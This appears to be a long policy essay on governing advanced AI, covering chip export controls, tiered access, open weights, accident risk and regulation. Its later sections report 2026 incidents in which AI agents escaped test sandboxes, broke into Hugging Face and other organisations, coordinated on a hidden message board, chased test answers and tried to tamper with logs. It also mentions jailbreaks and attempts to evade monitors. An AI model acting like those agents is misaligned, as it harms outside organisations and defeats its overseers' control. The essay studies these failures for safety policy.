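*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and computing power largely determines how capable a model is. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer of each chip, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits.

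Unlike uranium, a chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, which is too near to be in mainland China. Timings from several places narrow the area further. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. Hendrycks and his co-authors would also have chips switch themselves off if they crossed a forbidden border. They present these features as a supplement to inspections, because some smugglers would defeat them.

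The comparison with uranium is limited because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines bombs needing less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil would be enough and the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

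Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are the best at the time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a beginner attack a power grid. Chip controls can limit who builds frontier models, because that may take hundreds of thousands of chips. They are nearly useless for keeping a fixed capability from terrorists for long, because somebody will eventually be able to run a model that has it on eight chips in a basement.

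### American chip controls in late 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries, which the rules did not prevent. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

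The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a US rule that requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones combined. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from there. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme from January 2025 that was never enforced.

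The rule's limit is hundreds of times too small for training a model of the kind Toner describes, but about a hundred times what her man in the basement needs. The rule may therefore slow down Chinese companies that want to compete at the frontier, but it does almost nothing to stop a criminal with an open-weight model. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that American policymakers have never really agreed on the goal of the chip controls. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say whether the controls are working.

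Restrictions on access are also hard to enforce. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track their chips' locations. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman who supports the bill says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could be done. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies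 to use its tracking technology. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though chips are easier to track when their owners cooperate.

A tracking law could still be weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, quotes a March version of the Act that lets officials choose among several methods and gives them a year to impose one. One method is "periodic" inspection, but a data centre owner who can predict the date can move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand.

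In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review certain export licences, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the equipment to make its own chips. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia has meanwhile stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it had permission to sell to China.

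### Controlling access to a model

The company that trains a model has several further chances to control its use. It first measures what the model can do in dangerous fields, usually before release and with the safeguards off, since an attacker may find a way around them. It then compares the results with a threshold it set before it knew which products the threshold would affect. If the model exceeds the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers.

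Suppose a model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. The share is much higher if one trick defeats several layers, as often happens. For example, hackers got past Claude's refusals in 2025 with innocent-looking tasks that would also mislead a filter.

Attackers can also keep trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 20,000 attempts has an 86 per cent chance of getting through. If the company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent per account, and the attacker needs a thousand accounts to make 20,000 attempts. Monitoring and identity checks therefore make the filters more useful,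 although neither helps much once someone publishes a trick that works the first time.

Identity checks also allow tiered access, in which vetted users get capabilities that the public doesn't. A virologist could show where she works and why she needs detailed answers about a virus, much as she would when ordering the virus itself. The AI company can withdraw her access if she misuses it.

All these controls depend on the first measurement. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this measurement is becoming less reliable. Users can improve a model after its release by letting it work longer on each problem, which has allowed a small open-weight model to match larger ones, or by connecting it to tools and other models, as ARTEX does for hackers. Governments can combine it with secret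 data the developer never had. A company cannot test every combination before release, so a model that was below the threshold in testing may exceed it in use.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask how much an attacker with a given budget could get out of the model in a given time, which is easier to answer. They would also extend oversight to companies that build systems on top of models and to the cloud providers that run them. But they still expect testing before release to matter, and it is hard to see what could replace it, since a company that doesn't test has no basis for choosing safeguards.

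### Astra, Fable and Mythos

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all of these steps in public. The company's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, set two levels of concern for hacking, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because thieves or the company's own staff could misuse an unreleased model.

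On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unfinished, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity risk, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, identified it as the first model at that level. The company began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI plans to widen the group through a programme called Daybreak.

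The Critical label affected who got which version of the model, but it did not keep the model off the market. That is a reasonable use of a threshold if the safeguards hold. AISI's results on Zero Energy don't settle whether they do, because its testers had turned the safeguards off. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own safeguards were sufficient, and it had a strong commercial reason to release the model.

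Anthropic released a single model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and is for approved users. The separation matters because Mythos 5 without safeguards can make well-resourced attackers more capable. The arrangement makes it fairly clear who can use the riskier version, but it also makes those users targets. A hacker who steals a password from an approved organization, or gets a job at one, bypasses the filters that everyone else faces. Two levels of access are also rather crude, since a bank that needs help with its network doesn't need answers about biological viruses.

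### When the weights are public

Nearly all of these controls depend on users reaching the model through the developer's computers. Once the weights are public, people can run the model elsewhere, and the developer can't check who they are, read their requests, close their accounts or apply its filters. The model's training to refuse requests remains in the weights, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams can remove it cheaply. Nobody can recall the copies if a danger appears later.

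Leaking a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week someone had posted them publicly. Tiered access is therefore much safer if approved users can only send requests to a model than if they receive a copy.

Some controls remain available as AI spreads. A developer can test a model before publishing it, and can leave dangerous material out of its training or make it "unlearn" the material afterwards, which Bernardi and colleagues consider harder to undo than most safeguards. But unlearning also prevents students and vaccine researchers from getting that knowledge from the model. It suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can find and repair software flaws already has most of what it needs to exploit them.

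Open weights let more companies build on AI models, let outsiders study how the models work, and make power over the technology less concentrated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a security argument for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). If everyone relies on a few closed models, a flaw in one exposes everyone at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

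Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an international ban on publishing models that match an expert virologist. The case for banning these models is much stronger than for banning models that can hack. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions, and the few people who need such a model could get access through a vetted service. Defenders of ordinary computer networks are far more numerous and harder to vet. But a ban has to cover every country with capable developers. The two open-weight models that AISI tested for hacking in July were both Chinese, so an American ban would not have affected either.

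### Non-proliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their general policy non-proliferation, after the nuclear treaty. It combines controlling chips, protecting unpublished weights and putting safeguards on the models the public can use. It is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. They don't think companies could keep weights safe from a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals and many others would fail a security check. They hope instead that China will guard its own chips and weights, as Russia guards its uranium, because no government gains if terrorists get them.

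Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them. But she argues that keeping a fixed capability from everyone indefinitely would require ever more intrusive policing and would still fail. She would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can, for example, help power companies improve their security, or stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines faster.

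The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner supports limited measures to delay the spread of a capability, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to make society more resilient. The two sides disagree mainly about how long restriction can last and how much intrusion is worth accepting to extend it. Open-weight models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, so Toner's view looks more realistic for software than when she wrote it. In biology, restriction may last longer where it also covers laboratory materials.

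Bernardi and colleagues give the idea of adaptation a clearer structure. They divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, a person uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can:

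- avoid the attack by making staff addresses hard to find;
- defend against it by training staff and letting very few of them open secret files;
- limit the damage by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign army that buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

These measures still work if a model's weights leak, because the company doesn't need to know which model the criminal used or whether anybody had restricted it. But a government can't learn from the framework which measures are worth the money, and Bernardi and colleagues say their examples are only illustrations.

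Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner and reject non-proliferation as a basis for policy. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. They also fear that governments which rely on restriction will neglect other defences, so that one leak or one cheaper training method does far more damage. They prefer resilience, which they define as acting in advance to limit the harm from any shock. Somebody who uses AI to plan a biological attack still needs materials and equipment, so controls on those help against every attacker.

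This argument is right about the kind of defence but mostly leaves out how much is needed. The amount matters because the same control lets through twice as many attacks if AI doubles the number of attempts. The precedent Kapoor and Narayanan take from computer security has a similar weakness. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), an essay for the same institute, they observe that automatic tools have found software flaws at a superhuman rate for years, and that defenders made good use of them. But those tools only found flaws, and someone still had to plan and carry out the attack, whereas the Astra models took over AISI's test network by themselves.

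The same essay accepts that limiting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run by giving defenders time. It also explains why governments so often neglect resilience. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, while resilience requires money from Congress and work by thousands of hospitals, schools and local agencies. The essay treats this difficulty as a reason to make government work better, but it is equally a reason to doubt that resilience will be ready in time.

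### What can be ready in six months

Suppose a capability spreads *L* months after it first appears, that forecasters see it coming *w* months before it appears, and that restrictions delay its spread by a further *r* months. A defence that takes *D* months to prepare is ready in time if

$$D \le w + L + r.$$

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasts, which raise *w*, and limited restrictions, which raise *r*. Here *L* is six months, with no forecast and no extra restriction. The times in this table are rough guesses, except for the vaccine figure, which is based on Covid-19.

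| Defence | Time needed | Ready in six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing widely used software that updates itself | 1–2 months | Yes |
| Buying masks for health workers | 6 months | Perhaps, if factories have spare capacity |
| Developing and testing a new vaccine | 11 months | No |
| Replacing old control systems in power plants | Several years | No |
| Improving ventilation in most public buildings | Decades | No |

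Adaptation works best for software, partly because its makers can use the new model to find the flaws. A power plant that can't shut down needs more than six months to replace its controllers, though its owner could disconnect them from the internet within days.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Making enough for most of the world took much longer. Before an attack, nobody knows which virus to prepare for, so a government that wants to be ready has to stockpile things that work against many viruses, such as masks, or pay for research on broader vaccines years ahead.

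Restriction complements adaptation when the delay it adds is long enough to finish a protective measure. If forecasters gave three months' warning and restrictions added two months, they would bring the total to 11 months, just enough to develop a vaccine against a virus that was already an obvious threat. The same two months would add almost nothing to ventilation, because builders who improve 5 per cent of buildings a year would reach less than 1 per cent more in that time. Work on ventilation has to begin long before any particular model appears, and it is worth doing largely because it also reduces ordinary infections.

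A delay has some value even if nobody prepares. If a capability would cause an average of 0.1 serious incidents a year once it had spread, delaying its spread by six months prevents an average of 0.05 incidents. But incidents then occur at the same rate as they would have without the delay, so restriction has a lasting effect only if somebody uses the delay to prepare.

Restriction can also make adaptation harder. If a company lets no one outside use a new model, software makers can't use it to find flaws in their products, and *D* goes up along with *r*. Publishing the weights on the first day makes *L* zero, so even a defence that takes a month comes too late. Tiered access is better than either approach at protecting against hacking because it gives defenders the model before attackers have it, provided that it reaches the defenders who need it.

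### Who loses access

That condition is hard to meet. A large bank can prove who it is, sign a contract and employ people to use the model. A volunteer who maintains free software may not pass the vetting or even hear about it, although thousands of companies may depend on the code. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with the weakest defences. They welcome schemes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a powerful model for defensive work, but consider them insufficient.

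Access rules that favour established institutions will also exclude students, independent researchers and people in countries where the company knows few institutions. Chip controls put some foreign companies at a disadvantage. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that wants chips for medical research must now wait for an American licence, while American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

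Open-weight models are most valuable to people whom vetting excludes from the best closed models. A small hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad or asking anyone's permission. A ban on open weights would therefore do the most harm to those already excluded. Governments could reduce that harm by having a national agency run a restricted model for hospitals and volunteers and send them the flaws it finds along with fixes, though each hospital would still need someone to install the fixes.

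## AI that causes large-scale harm by accident

Vetting users and closing accounts can keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, but neither helps when a hospital or software company with good intentions runs an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. Because an accident, unlike an attack, doesn't require anyone to intend harm, even careful users and developers could cause one.

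Let *n* be the number of tasks, or runs, that people give to AI agents in a year, and *q* the chance that a run causes a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is

$$n \times q.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a one in 100,000 chance, *q*, of causing an accident, and that there are a million runs a year. The expected number of accidents is then ten a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 per cent. Someone who ran one task a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for an accident, so the risk can be tiny for each user but large across all users. To bring the yearly chance of any accident down to 1 per cent, developers would have to cut *q* to about one in 100 million.

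The accident rate per run, *q*, is also hard to measure. A tester would need about 300,000 runs without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, and the runs would have to resemble real use. Copies of a model share its flaws, so accidents may come in clusters. If the ten accidents expected each year came a thousand at a time, there would be none in 99 years out of 100, and the safety record would look excellent until the year with a thousand accidents.

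### Bad luck and bad incentives

Bostrom has two categories for devastation that nobody wants. A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation. The cause must be bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability. They may create only a probability of harm, which is then a risk externality, a risk they impose on others and do not pay for. By contrast, his Type-1 example, easy nukes, depends on someone wanting destruction.

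The first nuclear test shows how close deliberate and accidental harm can be. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could get hot enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of July 1945 confirmed this. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, later said he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

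If the calculations had been wrong, Trinity would have been close to a Type-0 disaster. Bostrom then supposes that the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everybody to wait but feared that Germany would not. If they had tested the bomb anyway, the race would have made the risk seem worth taking, even though nobody wanted the disaster. Bostrom classes that case as Type-2a.

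Castle Bravo, the test that released 15 megatons instead of 6, is a reason to distrust very small estimates. The scientists had given a range of 4 to 8, so the result was far outside what they thought possible. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about

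$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, and making the original figure even smaller would hardly change the total.

AI companies fit Type-2a better than Type-0, because they discuss the danger publicly and keep developing AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. More research won't remove an incentive to take known risks, although it can reveal hidden ones.

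### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident and concluded that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their staff are. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributed this to two properties. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that their designers did not foresee and their operators cannot see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it.

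Perrow expected "normal accidents" only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to others. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought a stuck valve had closed because its indicator light had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. A university is as complex as a reactor, but it is loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely leads to anything worse. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make a system harder to understand.

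Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organizations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. These organizations trained constantly, duplicated their checks and let junior staff stop an operation. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Perrow's theory is hard to test because people often learn how complex a system was only after it has failed. He was probably too pessimistic about what good organizations can do, but his advice to keep some slack in dangerous systems is still sound.

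Many AI agents can work at once, at high speed, on shared computers. Goemans and colleagues warn of cascading failures in systems such as financial markets, where agents react to one another. They add that if future models keep learning after release, a safe one could accidentally lose its safety training. Testing each model separately before release would miss both problems.

Unlike the stuck valve in Perrow's examples, an agent that training has rewarded for finishing tasks may search for a way around the safety system. A long record without failures is therefore less reassuring for agents than for valves. Such a record is weak evidence about future attacks for the same reason, since attackers also look for ways around safeguards.

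### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents that should have stayed isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 took part in the attack. They obtained limited private data and login credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but that customer data and products were unaffected.

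The agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July, a security team repaired an outage the agents had caused and unintentionally erased their message board. The people in charge did not know what the board was, so they restarted the tests, and agents soon built another. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

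In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. It later found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The table includes two more cases, from The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

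| Agents | What they reached | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in hacking tests | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Limited private data and credentials taken |
| Anthropic's, in misconfigured tests | Three organizations | Unauthorised access; harmful software ran on 15 systems |
| One of OpenAI's | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files accessed; no patient records found |
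| Agents in a test by Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI's website | Probing and impersonation of staff; no private data accessed |

Carlson (2026) mentions an agent that altered another organization's database in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that, by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This figure suggests that the well-known cases are a small part of the total, though it is not a count of successful break-ins.

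There are no reports of deaths or injuries from any of these incidents. They are evidence that large numbers of agents can act outside their limits for weeks before anyone understands what is happening. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would lead to a disaster, which would require agents to reach and disrupt something like a power grid or a hospital's equipment.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents in AISI's tests took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate in those tests could plausibly be between 4 and 15 per cent. Using this figure as *q* would be a mistake, because an unauthorised action may do no harm and the tests are not a sample of ordinary use.

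### What the agents were trying to do

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test and went looking for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had got it, and days of intrusion did not improve their scores.

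Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents sometimes recognised that they were going too far. In its written reasoning, one called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated over doing unauthorised harm, and within six minutes a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

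This was still an accident as defined earlier, because the people running the system did not intend the harm, although a person who behaved the same way would be committing burglary. Regulators have to plan for accidents that develop like deliberate attacks, with agents trying one route after another. They can do this without deciding whether a model can have real intentions.

### Whether these were ordinary security failures

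Some experts attribute these incidents mostly to familiar mistakes. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Anthropic's models got out because tests were misconfigured. On this view, the companies need competent network security, as any bank does, and the incidents don't justify slowing AI research.

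OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Weak security doesn't explain why the agents attempted the breach. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent each other unauthorised messages, and that training had reinforced the probing.

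The ordinary explanation is right that OpenAI might well have prevented the July attack if the team that saw the messages in May had told the right people. But it also assumes that a company can fix its defences and then rely on them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An investigator who studied the breach called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one. That is a personal opinion, and the small amount of damage so far doesn't show whether it is right.

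### Containment during training and testing

Most controls on misuse, including tiered access, begin when a company releases a model. The risk of accidents may be highest earlier, when the company is testing a highly capable model with the safeguards off and has not yet decided how dangerous it is. Containment then depends on isolated computers, close monitoring and a reliable way to shut everything down.

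OpenAI has since built more isolated test environments, cut off internet access and put more computing power into monitoring models' written reasoning. It then had teams of agents look for ways out. They found several, some using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as concluding only that no route remained that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

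METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, reported in October that they had found other weaknesses during an earlier review. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

Developers can also reduce the number of escape attempts. Since most of the problems occurred on unsolved tasks, a company could remove tasks with no known solution, or reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. Isolation would still be necessary, but these measures address a cause of escape attempts that isolation does not.

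### Reporting and investigation

Airlines have become much safer partly because investigators publish the causes of crashes, so other airlines can fix the same faults. AI companies share much less. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 publicly reported incidents, compiled by the security company Manifold, in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Without those details, other developers can hardly tell whether their own agents have the same problem.

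Outside investigators can report what a company leaves out, if they have enough access. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and took no payment. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the two months in which the behaviour developed. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents tried to tamper with logs, so investigators can't assume a company's records are accurate even when the company is honest.

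METR has since asked for much more, according to The Decoder. It wants investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This is closer to how officials investigate a plane crash. It would also give outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets. The same problem kept inspectors out of satellite factories, though a company can choose an auditor it trusts more readily than a state can accept a rival's inspectors.

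### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to identify how their platforms could fail and show that they had controlled the risks. Operators had to make this argument to a regulator, which could reject it.

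The developer of an AI agent could argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that containment would stop it, or that its training makes it very unlikely to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. OpenAI could hardly make it for GPT-6 Astra, which can take over a hardened network by itself. The other two arguments need evidence about rare behaviour, which testers find hard to collect.

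Safety cases can become mere paperwork. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had not looked hard enough for reasons to doubt it. A regulator therefore needs staff who can find the flaws in a company's argument, and hiring them away from the companies would be expensive.

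### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, in a document similar to a safety case.

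Since January 2026, California's law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a usual deadline of 72 hours.

These deadlines are much shorter than the 70 days companies have typically taken, but they apply only to incidents that qualify. Under California's definition, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Developers may never have to tell the state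 about a near miss in which no one is hurt, even though near misses let an industry learn with the least harm.

### Liability and insurance

Reporting rules tell others about an accident, while liability makes the company pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, but courts could collect at most $100 billion before the company went bankrupt. The precaution then saves everyone together $10 billion on average, but saves the company only

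$$0.01 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$1\text{ billion}.$$

The company would lose money by taking it. Larger penalties would not help once they exceed what the company can pay.

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. After Three Mile Island, the insurers quickly paid the living expenses of people who had left their homes.

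A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' tests, as nuclear utilities came to care about each other's plants. But the cap on liability is a subsidy, since the public bears the cost of any damage above it. Insurers would also have trouble setting prices, because they have decades of data on fires and car crashes but only a couple of years of incidents with AI agents, and one shared flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Liability probably works best for more ordinary accidents, where a court can trace the damage to a company that is still able to pay for it.

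### What the companies paused

A pause is the bluntest control on accidents, because a model that isn't running can't do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it since the summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the first pause after the Hugging Face attack. The second followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

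| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
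| Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 |

Anthropic's latest delay is meant to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and did not follow an incident, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

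These pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI used its 11 days to find and fix flaws. But a pause only postpones the risk unless the developer changes something in the meantime, and outsiders have largely had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they changed.

A developer that pauses alone also bears all the losses, while everyone shares the benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its training. If customers move to a competitor that takes the same risks, the pause may not make the public much safer.

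### The proposal to slow down

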